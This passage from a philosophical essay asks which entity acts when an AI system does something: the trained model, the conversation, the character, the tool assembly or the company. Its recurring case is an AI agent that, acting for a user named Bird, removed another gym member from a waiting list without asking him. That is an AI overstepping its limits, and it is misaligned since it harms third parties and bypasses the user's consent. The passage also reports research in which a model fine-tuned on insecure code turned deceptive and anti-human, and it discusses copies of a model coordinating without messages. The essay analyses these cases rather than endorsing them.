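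The claim that AI systems are "without intelligence" is harder to defend in either case. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that models now match or exceed human accuracy on many tests of reasoning, and that Floridi's framework does not adequately explain what the models still lack.

### The trained model and the running conversation

If there is a second agent, it is hard to say which thing it is. *The Pando Problem*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, uses the climber Reinhold Messner to show how much we usually take for granted about individuals. When Messner reached the summit of Everest, his body, mind and motives all arrived together, so nobody asked which of them had got there. The title refers to a grove in Utah of some 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. The grove could be counted as one tree because the trunks share their roots and genes,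 or as thousands because cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing.

According to Kulveit, people who work on AI safety most often have the trained model in mind. If the agent is the trained model, Bird was dealing with a single agent that was also serving a huge number of other people. Everything particular to his errand, including his gym account and the notes about his classes, would be outside that agent.

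In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers to the view that the model itself is the agent. A model is a mathematical function, which could exist without anyone ever running it. It does not change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

The hardware that runs the model is at least a physical thing, but it fits the role of agent even less well. A provider may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each chip handles many people's conversations at once. This doesn't necessarily mean that no single entity persists through a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, compares the case to an online shopping cart, which exists on machines around the world and still keeps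 track of what you put in it.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. "Quasi" means that the system behaves in a way we can interpret as believing or wanting. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that this definition is deliberately neutral about whether the beliefs are real.

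The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the lasting partner in a conversation with an AI is an illusion. A model runs afresh for every piece of text, and in his view the only links between one run and the next are the transcript and the fact that the same model processes it.

Beckmann and Butlin answer by looking at how the software works. For each piece of text, the model stores some numbers that work like an index and others that hold the content. When it processes a later piece, it uses the index to find relevant earlier content and blends that content into its processing. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the 101st piece of text can draw on 64,000 such links to earlier positions.

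Some of the internal steps between a model's input and its output resemble plans. Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin compare this representation to an intention because it came before the behaviour and helped cause what it represented.

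Birch could reply that the links contain very little that the transcript and the model do not already determine. Beckmann and Butlin themselves explain that if a conversation moves to another server, the same model can read the transcript and rebuild almost exactly the same stored numbers. That may matter for consciousness, Birch's subject, but it matters less for agency, where the important question is whether an earlier state directs later behaviour. The rabbit example is decent evidence that it can.

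Providers sometimes switch models in the middle of a conversation, and two versions of the conversation view differ on whether the same individual continues. Chalmers holds that it does, and calls this individual a thread. Beckmann and Butlin count two agents, even if the user notices no change, because the new model cannot use the old one's stored numbers. In the rhyme example, if the switch came after "His hunger", the new model would have to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit".

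Treating the running conversation as the agent also puts the boundary between human and machine in an odd place, within a text they share rather than cleanly between them. The model processes the user's words with the same machinery as its own and stores the results together. Bird's messages and the writer's "The town changed slowly, and" would therefore be part of the agent, or at least part of its memory.

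### The character

Many people would say that they talk to somebody, such as a polite and eager assistant, rather than to a model or a conversation. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) treats this figure as a part that the model plays, like an actor improvising on a stage. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters. It rejects the conclusion one might draw from the comparison with acting, that the character does not exist and so cannot do anything, but stays neutral on whether characters are conscious.

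There is experimental evidence that the character has more substance than the comparison with acting might suggest. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code gave none. Later work traced the change to directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Researchers can produce the bad behaviour by pushing the activity along such a direction, and reduce it by pushing the other way.

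Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B. They started from a conversation that had drawn it away from its usual assistant character and altered only the stored numbers for its past replies. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one model, but it suggests that a character is something the model carries forward internally, as well as something a reader finds in the text.

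If the character is the individual, it could be either the part of one conversation in which that character is active or the machinery that produces the character wherever it appears. Both views have trouble with sudden changes. After an iron rod went through his skull, the railway worker Phineas Gage became so unlike himself that people said he was "no longer Gage", yet we normally count him as the same man. A model that changes character in mid-conversation likewise keeps access to everything stored before the change, so if the new character is a new agent, it begins with another agent's memories.

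If the character is the agent, the user may have helped to make it. Chalmers receives emails from people who believe that long conversations have brought out a conscious being, a recurring character he calls "Aura". Researchers have watched a model shift towards this character as a user keeps asking about the model's experience. The user's part in what such an agent does is hard to separate from the agent's own. Nothing in the reports suggests that Bird shaped the character in this way. He seems to have dealt with a version of the standard helpful assistant, which its developers shaped, and the removal looks like an attempt to help him with too little regard for a stranger. If that assistant character is the agent, the developers' training is part of what it is, while Bird's request is only something it responded to.

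### The model with its tools, the copies and the company

In the gym booking, the best candidate for the agent is probably the whole assembly of model, harness, memory and tools. The assembly scores much higher on efficacy because nothing could have reached the waiting list without the harness. It also better meets Floridi and Sanders's criterion of adaptability, since notes from earlier steps change what it does later.

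But this candidate for a second agent would be made partly of Bird's own permissions and belongings. The assembly included his gym account, because the program had to act through it, and whatever he had told the program about his classes. If he had disconnected the account, the agent could no longer have acted on the list.

The machine agent may not be very unified either. A reader commenting on *The Pando Problem* points out that its parts can run on different models and play different characters while leaving notes for each other, and suggests that it resembles an organisation. A person who approves a step or corrects a note might then count as another member of the organisation, which is close to saying that human and machine form a single agent.

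Kulveit also considers a much larger agent, made up of all of today's leading models. They have similar designs and training, and the same tricks work against many of them, so together they might behave like a loosely coordinated organism. He invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fight, which is hard because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left. If the person at the top of Bird's waiting list had also used an agent built on the same model, and all the copies were one agent, it would have taken a place from one of its users and given it to another. Bird would then have been dealing with the other member's assistant as well as his own.

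Kulveit thinks copies could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the others will do. That would explain why they behave alike, but identical thermostats also behave alike, and nobody thinks they form a single thermostat. A set of copies that divides up work and settles disagreements would be a stronger candidate for being a single agent than a set that only shares its training.

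Finally, someone who says "the AI did it" may mean the company. Companies are the most familiar non-human agents: they own property, sign contracts and appear in court. If Anthropic is the other party, the boundary runs between Bird and an organisation of people, and the machine is that organisation's product. This reading fits decisions about how to train a model well, but it fits the removal less well, because nobody at the company decided on it or, as far as the reports go, knew about it at the time.

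### Whether people only treat machines as agents

With so many candidates, one might suspect that there is no agent. Fabian Anicker and two fellow sociologists instead ask when people start treating AI systems as agents. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle build on their work and argue that agency is always something people attribute to each other or to things, never a property an individual simply has. They cite a study in which some people found a chatbot agent-like after talking to it and others did not.

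For the same reason, they reject the idea that agency comes in degrees. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". A profile like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's doesn't reduce agency to one number, but it still treats each dimension as belonging to the system.

Timaite and Castelle worry that if the public comes to see AI systems as agents, blame can move from the companies that build them to the systems themselves, which benefits the companies. Something a little like this happened after the gym booking, when OpenClaw's creator said that any harness could have produced the episode. Whether or not he meant to, he moved attention from his own software to the model. The danger is real, but it isn't evidence about whether the program acted, because a claim that is convenient for a company can still be true.

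Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, makes the sceptical case that people who talk to a chatbot are playing along with a fiction, as they might with a character in a story. This describes many conversations well but fits AI agents less well. Bird could have treated the program's apology as a line in a story, but the other member had still lost a place.

Functionalists answer that attributing agency to a system helps explain its behaviour. The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Fourie describes a similar argument by the philosopher Christian List, who holds that firms and states really are agents because social science cannot otherwise make sense of what they do. For List, an agent has internal states that represent how things are, others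 that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He thinks these could exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". If we accept that firms are agents, it would be odd to deny agency to a program only because it is a program.

The reply holds only if there is no better explanation, and for language models imitation is an obvious rival. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that a model learned to sound like a person by imitating people, whereas an animal in pain did not learn to look that way by copying other creatures in pain. The paper is about consciousness, but the point also applies to agency. Imitation is enough to explain the gym agent's apology, but less clearly enough to explain the removal. To make Bird third, the program had to find something that worked on that particular booking system, and we can better predict what it would try next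 if we describe it as seeking a way to move him up than if we describe it as copying human text.

That gives functionalists a reasonable case for calling the program an agent in their sense, though Velasquez, a critic of corporate agency, would say that it has only "as-if" purposes. But that case does not give them a single place to draw the line between the program and Bird, because the right candidate depends on the question. We need the whole assembly, including Bird's account, to explain how his name moved up the list. If agents running on the same model keep putting their users ahead of strangers, we would look to the character or the training to explain why, and Bird would matter little.

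## The view that the human agent extends through the machine

The best candidate for a second agent in the gym booking included Bird's own account and permissions, so perhaps Bird was the only agent. The program may have been part of him for a time, much as the stick is part of how Bateson's blind man walks. Similarly, the writer may have used a model to finish her own sentence, as she might use pencil and paper to do a sum.

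The main argument for this view comes from the philosophy of mind and concerns thinking rather than acting. But if a person's thinking can happen partly outside her body, it is natural to say that she, the agent who acts on it, extends beyond her body too.

### Tetris and Otto's notebook

In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her mind, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine another player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it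 is outside her skull. Excluding the button for that reason would assume that thinking stops at the skull, which is the point in question.

The parity principle in philosophy is the general rule that anything in the world that does a job we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head is part of the person's thinking.

A second example extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, in which he writes whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory.

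Clark and Chalmers reject the more cautious view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds "one step too many". Otto uses the notebook constantly, so we would have to mention it whenever we explained what he did. That would be like explaining everything Inga does by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and the notebook explains why, just as a faulty memory would.

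Not every useful object counts. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- Where the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something for it to count as a belief, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever doing so. But they accept that their argument makes Otto, who uses a notebook as his memory, consist partly of that notebook. Interfering with such a person's surroundings may then sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

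### The mathematician's pencil

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that defenders of the extended mind commit the coupling-constitution fallacy when they show that a person is closely connected to an object and then conclude that the object is part of the person's mind. The paper opens with a joke about this inference, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to it but are not part of it. Similarly, a rock would not become part of someone's memory just because he always carried it and trusted it completely.

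Clark wrote a direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. The 1998 argument, at any rate, did not claim that pencils think. It claimed that a person and an object can together form a system that does the thinking, and that the system performs worse without the object, as it would without part of the brain. A single brain cell doesn't know what 2 + 2 is either, and nobody takes that as a reason to leave it out of the mathematician's thinking. The rock is different from the notebook because it stores nothing that guides what its owner does. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. (This is Zed Adams, whereas Aizawa's co-author is Fred Adams.)

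The charge of fallacy therefore seems unfair, but which jobs count as thinking is still a good question. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve some content that is not derived, and must consist of kinds of process that, on present evidence, happen only in brains. As Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, they accept that minds could extend beyond the head but deny that ours do.

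The ink in Otto's notebook fails the first condition, and so does a language model's output, whose meaning comes from human writing. Clark objects that we can think by picturing the overlapping circles of a logic diagram, although only convention gives the overlap its meaning. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention explains what the circles mean on paper, while the picture in someone's head may get its meaning in another way. That seems a fair answer about the circles, but the writer understands the words she reads, so the whole process of writing with the model does include underived content. The condition excludes the model only if we assess its part separately, and the original dispute is about whether we should.

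Adams and Aizawa's second condition has held up less well. They inferred that brains work differently from consumer electronics from the fact that brains can process language, recognise faces and drive cars, while phones and personal computers could not. Computers now do all three. They may still use different principles, but that can no longer be inferred from a difference in ability in the case of language.

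Adams and Maher propose a different condition, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. If a writer takes responsibility for her essay, it is hard to see what the model would add to that. A system that did take responsibility as a whole would look more like a group agent than an extended person.

### The accepted sentence under Otto's conditions

The suggested ending meets the condition of availability, since it appeared beside the writer's cursor faster than Otto can find a page in his notebook. The model is a constant in her life, as the notebook is in Otto's, if she rarely finishes a sentence without glancing at the suggestions, but not if she writes half her drafts by hand. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would fail several of the conditions for anyone who was not unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them, but many people must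 now be that reliant and trusting.

The ending fails the third condition. The writer read the words and decided she liked them before she pressed the key, whereas Otto accepts the 53rd Street address in his notebook without judging it first. In a later version that Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark says that the user should not usually scrutinize the information critically, the way we scrutinize other people's opinions. The writer judged the suggestion more as she would a friend's remark.

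It also fails the fourth condition. The ending did not exist until she paused, so she can't have endorsed it earlier. Dropping this condition would not help much, because it would still be odd to say that she had the bakery in mind before she read about it.

A defender could answer that Otto is the wrong comparison, because his notebook stores beliefs, whereas writing is a process, like rotating a shape. If the ending had popped into the writer's head, as phrases do, we would count its arrival as part of her thinking, so by the parity principle its arrival on the screen should count too. This is a better argument than the one from Otto, but it would also make a friend who leaned over and supplied the same words part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers accept something close to this when they suggest that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. But the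 waiter only remembers what the customer already likes, while the friend comes up with something new.

### A tool that predicts its user

Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that in the classic examples, nearly all the complexity was on the human side of the connection. A language model, by contrast, often predicts what the writer is about to type. They compare writing with one to having a shadow that could push you in the direction you were already going.

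According to some theories, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register, including the effects of the body's own movements. If that is right, Barandiaran and Almendros suggest, autocomplete may be the first case in which a person's surroundings give the brain the prediction it was about to make. Before moving her fingers, the writer sees the words they would have typed. This happens more clearly when she types "I look forward to" in an email and the software adds "hearing from you" than in the bakery example, where she had no ending in mind.

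The argument about explanation also works differently in the writer's case. We can explain why Otto went to 53rd Street without mentioning the notebook, because it only preserves what he once learned. But explaining why the essay mentions a bakery requires mentioning the model, since the writer's taste explains only why she accepted the ending.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model, rather than a person, can have something like Otto's notebook. They connected an OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in total. When someone asks a question, an app turns it into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and adds them to the model's input. Smart and colleagues conclude that the resulting system, "Digital Andy", does not qualify as an extended AI system,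 even though it uses a store outside the model to answer questions about the extended mind.

Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas the app looks things up for Digital Andy before the model receives the question. The writer's position is similar to Digital Andy's, because the word processor offered its ending without being asked. If reaching for the notebook is part of what makes it Otto's, the suggested ending belongs to the writer less than the address belongs to Otto, even before we consider who composed the ending.

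### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think such cases need a separate category. In their opening example, someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and gets stuck. "Abstruse," says a colleague, and the speaker gratefully uses the word. The speaker already held the opinion and lacked only the word. They call this "midtended," meaning that it falls between what a person *intends*, which comes from within, and what *extends* a person, which runs through things outside.

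Their definition of midtension has three parts. First, an agent, X, is intentionally producing something, Z. Second, the contributions of another generative system, Y, become part of that intentional activity rather than just outside help with it. Third, X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z. Midtension requires more than a person and a machine working side by side, since the person must adopt what the machine adds as part of what she is doing.

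Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo distinguish cases along two dimensions. Width is how much context the system responds to. For someone writing an academic paper, it ranges from the last word typed, through the whole draft and the sources for it, to everything the author has ever written or read. Depth is the scale at which the machine's contributions enter the work:

| Depth | Where the contribution enters | Example |
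|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finished product | A whole text or song |
| 1 | Creative unit | A paragraph or musical phrase |
| 2 | Unit of perception and action | A word or note |
| 3 | Movement that usually escapes awareness | A letter within a text |
| 4 | The body's sense of its own position and movement | A prosthesis |
| 5 | Nerve cells | A brain-computer interface |

They call the shallowest level conversation, as when someone types a request and receives a finished picture. They call the deepest level introtension and are relieved that it is still mostly out of reach. Midtension lies between the two. The bakery ending counts as midtension because it is less than a sentence. Bird's booking does not, because he handed over an errand and got back a result. Bird's program did far more than the writer's, yet his exchange was shallower, so depth doesn't measure how much the machine does.

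Theories of extended cognition generally assume that only the human generates anything, while the tool responds, so they tend to treat a tool as better integrated the less its user notices it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give the counterexample of a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. She may feel that her play is flowing perfectly while the racket anticipates her movements and changes her shot. They also adapt an example from the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, who holds that a potter thinks with the clay because its resistance helps form the pot. Generative AI, they write, is like clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

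The closest familiar parallel to the machine is another person, such as a colleague who supplies a word or a fellow musician in a jazz improvisation. The proponents of midtended cognition therefore place it nearer to social than to extended cognition. They do not call it social because they do not think the machine is an autonomous agent, which also means that we cannot negotiate with it as we can with a colleague.

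However, this definition does not establish that there is only one agent. Y can be a person, and the colleague's agency doesn't stop the speaker from owning the word "abstruse". A functionalist could therefore accept the definition and still count the model as a second agent. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's conclusion that there is only one agent depends on the enactive conditions, and midtension adds no support for it.

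### Verbeek's cyborg intentionality

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives technology a more active part than Otto's notebook has. His *Cyborg intentionality* (2008) distinguishes three ways in which a person and a technology can be directed at the world. In mediated intentionality, a person is directed at something through an artefact, as when she looks through glasses. In hybrid intentionality, the technology merges with the person. The online education platform FutureLearn gives cochlear implants and pacemakers as examples. In composite intentionality, the artefact has a directedness of its own, which adds to the person's.

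The writer and her model come closest to the composite kind. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo object that in Verbeek's account the technology is directed only towards the world, not back towards its user. A language model that adapts to the writer's style and predicts her next word is directed at her as well. The difference is real, but it depends on the setting, since a model that completes a sentence from the previous few words is hardly directed at anyone in particular.

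*Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* also criticises Verbeek's analyses of hybrid intentionality, because they seem to assume something exclusively human that technology only affects afterwards, although his own school of thought holds that people and technologies shape each other from the start. The same criticism applies to midtended cognition, whose definition begins with a human who is producing something before the machine contributes.

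### Whether endorsement makes a sentence one's own

All these accounts except Verbeek's rely heavily on the person accepting what the tool provides. Otto endorses what his notebook contains, and the writer adopts what her model suggests. The accounts are harder to apply when she accepts a sentence she would never have written.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo list several reasons why a writer might adopt a machine's suggestion. It may contain the words she was about to use, or those she would have found with a clearer mind, more research or different reading. She may also accept it out of trust, laziness or fear that her own writing is worse. These cases range from the machine completing her thought to replacing it, but all can count as midtension if she keeps some sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that this sense does not guarantee an authentic product. The sense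 of authorship can also be mistaken, and experiments on felt ownership can test whether it is.

It would be too strict to require that she would have written the sentence anyway. A poet may find a word in a rhyming dictionary that would never have occurred to her, and nobody thinks the poem is less hers. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that unaided writing also combines producing words, often without planning them, and checking them. The writer keeps the unplanned words she finds right and rejects those that are not what she meant. So people who write alone also make some of their words their own by endorsing them.

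But endorsement doesn't settle who composed the words. A man who buys a birthday card with a printed verse may mean every line, which makes the greeting his, but he did not write the verse. Similarly, the writer's endorsement makes her the one who tells readers that nobody noticed until the bakery closed. That is a good answer to the question of ownership, at least for what the essay asserts, but it doesn't answer the question of share.

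Endorsement also has to meet two conflicting requirements. For the model to work like Otto's notebook, the writer should accept its suggestions without much scrutiny. But for her acceptance to make a new sentence hers, she should consider whether it says what she means. The more carefully she does this, the more she treats the model as someone else. If she stops, the model becomes more like part of her mind, but her pressing the key is weaker evidence of what she thinks. Otto avoids this problem because he considered the address when he wrote it down.

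Even someone who carefully endorses a choice can miss an outside influence on it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who is hesitating over the wine when her AI glasses whisper "Txakoli Generative", a white wine. She orders it because it suits the fish and her taste. Two other wines would have suited her as well, but this producer had paid for promotion. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people act of their own free will when they are moved by desires they want to be moved by. The diner may well pass this test, since she wants a wine like this and is happy to want it. Her endorsement shows that the wine meets her standards, but not why she heard about this wine instead of the others. The more the system knows about her, the harder this influence is to detect, because suggestions that serve the company's aims can seem to come from her own tastes.

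The gym booking raises a problem about when endorsement happens. Bird asked the program to put the other member back, so on a test of endorsement the removal was not his act. If he had accepted the result and kept the place, the test would apparently make the same removal his. It seems wrong that whether he did something could depend on how he felt about the result afterward. A person who could wait for the outcome before endorsing anything could also disown whatever went badly. The test works better for the accepted sentence, because the writer endorsed it before it became part of the essay.

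Extending human agency through a language model works well only if the user can judge the words it produces, and using the model may weaken that ability. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare this risk to driving, which makes people less fit so that they have to go to the gym, and to calculators, which have reduced our skill at arithmetic. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, similarly warn that generative AI may reduce students' own cognitive activity.

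The evidence so far is mixed. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students supported by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students supported by a human expert. But the ChatGPT group did markedly less to monitor and regulate their own work, and endorsement depends on that kind of checking. The students were observed during a task, so this is evidence that they used the skill less, not that they had lost it. Other studies in the same review found small to medium improvements in higher-order thinking, because a model can also give people alternatives to compare and feedback to work through.

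Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo propose writing against the model's suggestions, which would exercise the writer's judgement instead of replacing it. The writer could read the ending about the bakery, decide that it is predictable and write about the school instead. The model would still have influenced her sentence, although she had endorsed nothing it produced.

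## The view that human and machine together form one agent

When the writer rejects the bakery and writes about the school, neither she nor the model may have been able to come up with the school alone. If so, the two of them together may be the author of the sentence. Defenders of the extended mind still count the human as the one agent, but on the view that the pair forms one agent, she is only part of that agent, as a judge is part of a court.

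Courts, firms and committees are the obvious models for such an agent, since philosophers have argued for decades about whether groups act.

### How a committee can hold a view its members reject

The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation acts through its internal decision structure, which Fourie summarises as an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. Suppose an engineer recommends closing a factory, an accountant objects to the cost, and the board votes to close it. The chart determines whose advice reaches the board, and the rules determine what counts as the board's decision. French believed that this structure lets us truthfully redescribe several people raising their hands as the company closing a factory.

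List developed a set of conditions for agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, and in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* he applies them to both groups and machines. A group needs something like beliefs, something like goals and the capacity to act on both. To function well, it also has to be reasonably consistent as a whole. List holds that cooperation alone is not enough, so when workers strike or villagers build something together, the agents are still the individual people.

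An example shows why the group's view might be its own. A gym's three-person committee must suspend a member if and only if he broke a rule and the breach harmed someone.

| | Did he break a rule? | Did it harm someone? | Suspend him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. The committee could vote only on suspension, but then it would have no agreed reasons for its decision. If it instead votes on the two conditions and applies its rules to the results, it suspends him, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

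If suspension also requires that the breach was deliberate, and each member doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one and the committee suspends someone whom none of its members would suspend. List cites formal results that generalise this point. The members' views taken together may determine the group's view, but we cannot in general infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on that question alone.

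### Velasquez's objection

Manuel Velasquez, French's main critic in Fourie's account, replied that actions originate in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself, which carries out their intentions while also shaping them. He later added that only individual people literally have purposes, because only they have conscious minds. In his view, we ascribe purposes to a firm either by analogy with a person or because someone, such as a court, has declared that the firm should count as having them.

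This seems plausible at first in the gym committee, because nobody would have been suspended if the three members had not voted. List replies that contributing to an action does not make it one's own. He thinks members are responsible for what a group does only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the structure that led to it. Velasquez could reply that Ana, Ben and Carla all intended to abide by the result, whatever it was. That reply works for three people who chose their own rules, but less well for a clerk who applies rules written before she was born.

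The objection has an awkward consequence for Bird and his program. If every action originates in someone with a conscious mind, the removal either originated in a person or was not an action. Bird says the removal did not occur to him, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about it. Velasquez would probably have to agree with Johnson that a machine ran after a person took a risk.

### Whether a person and a program can meet the conditions

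List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures as the hardware. He also notes that people are the components of a group, whereas they usually only design and deploy an AI system. In a joint agent, the human and the AI system would both be components.

The voters in the voting example need not all be human. A person and a program can also reach a joint verdict that differs from the one each would reach alone. Suppose the gym's software decides whether a booking broke a rule, and the manager decides whether anyone was harmed. The software classifies the booking as a breach, but would have classified it as harmless if it had been deciding that instead. The manager thinks that someone was harmed but that no rule was broken. Together they suspend the member, which neither would have done alone.

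They can do this only because someone has divided up the questions and fixed a rule for combining the answers. The writer has no such arrangement with her model. She decides which of its suggestions go into the essay, every aim involved is hers, and attributing aims to the pair explains nothing more about the essay. Bird's arrangement had slightly more structure, since the program had permission to use his account, but it still looks more like villagers cooperating badly than like a firm. Apparently no rule required the program to consult him before it affected other people, and when he found out what it had done, he wanted it undone.

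A better candidate for a single agent would be a lasting arrangement with shared records, in which the program can make some decisions alone and needs a person's approval for others. Organisations that assign some roles to programs may come closer to this than one person with one AI assistant.

The other members of the group also have to respond to the machine in the right way. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed societies of living insects and robots. The robots reproduced the insects' chemical cues, movements and contact, and the insects treated them as other insects. The mixed groups reached consensus much as all-insect groups do, and the robots could shift the group's choice even when outnumbered. An insect colony choosing a shelter doesn't weigh reasons as a board does, so this is evidence about collective behaviour more than about group agency. Still,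 the robots became working parts of the collective even though their internal workings were nothing like an insect's.

### Bratman's plans and Gilbert's commitments

Two friends who paint a house together are doing more than painting in the same place, though they do not become a firm. Philosophers say the friends have a shared intention, but disagree about what that consists of.

Michael Bratman explains shared intention through the plans of individuals, without appealing to a group mind. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it together, each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, and they know this about each other. Their detailed plans also have to fit together. If one means to paint the house red and the other blue, they have to settle on a color before they can carry out the project.

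To take part, a machine would need states that work like plans, a tendency to adjust them to its partner's plans, and some representation of the project as joint. AI agents write out steps and revise them, so a functionalist might say they already meet much of this requirement. The gym booking went wrong because the program's plan and Bird's did not fit together. By his account, Bird's plan for moving up did not include pushing someone out. A program that checked with him before changing another member's place would have come closer to what Bratman describes.

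Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe each other. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead without a word, the other can fairly complain. Neither can call off the walk alone, because they have made a joint commitment, which in her account makes them a single "plural subject". She does not require each walker to have a matching private intention. A machine would therefore need fewer plans than Bratman requires, but it would have to be able to owe and be owed something. Such obligations are hard to find between the writer and the model. The writer does not let the model down by closing her laptop mid-sentence. If the model stops working, she may have a complaint against the company she pays, but the model has broken no promise to her.

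Zhang and Varshney take a further requirement from the philosopher Sebastian Rödl. A playwright and an actor creating a play each know what they are doing, and each knows that the other knows it. Zhang and Varshney argue that if the playwright replaces the actor with a program that reads the lines aloud, he may get a good performance but is now working alone. They assert that the program lacks consciousness without arguing for it at length.

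Even if they are right, it follows only that the program cannot share an intention. List says that organised groups often rely on joint action, but he does not think joint action makes them agents. In a company of ten thousand people, most employees have never heard of each other, so mutual awareness cannot connect every part to every other. A program might have a role in such a company's decisions without sharing an intention with anybody.

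### Hanson's extended agencies

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, sets much weaker conditions for a joint agent than List or Gilbert. He holds that if an action needs several participants, human or not, the subject that performs it consists of all of them. He calls this an extended agency. For example, when a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, Hanson attributes the act to the student, the database, and the hardware and software that connect them, while most people would say that the student did it with the catalogue's help. An extended agency needs no decision structure or shared plan, so the writer and her model qualify, as do a carpenter and a hammer.

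Hanson thinks such a subject can also be morally responsible. In his example, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that the car has no awareness or choice, and he does not hold it responsible by itself. But he argues that awareness and choice are not enough for responsibility, because someone must also have carried out the act. The two people and the car carried out the murder, so he holds the three together responsible.

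In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. He argued that being causally necessary for an outcome is not enough to make an object morally responsible for it. Hanson's 2009 paper partly avoids the objection by assigning responsibility only to the whole. But the murder could not have happened without the victim either, and nobody would count him as part of the agency that killed him. Hanson allows us to ignore participants that make little difference, such as the model of the car, or that are always present, such as gravity. The victim fits neither exception, so to leave him out Hanson would have to appeal to what the killers used or controlled, which would again give the humans a special place.

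Hanson's better argument is that human and machine contributions are hard to separate. Genes, childhood, training and passing impulses all shape what a person does, but we hold her responsible as a whole, without working out how much each contributed. Hanson recommends treating Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for organs, the same way. He thinks that if such a system learned from experience, it would eventually become impossible to say which part of a ranking came from people and which from software.

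The comparison leaves out that a person can explain herself, apologise and decide to behave differently, while Eurotransplant cannot do these things without its staff. She does them as one person, whatever mixture of causes produced her, and this is a large part of why it makes sense to hold her responsible as a whole.

### Mele's history requirement

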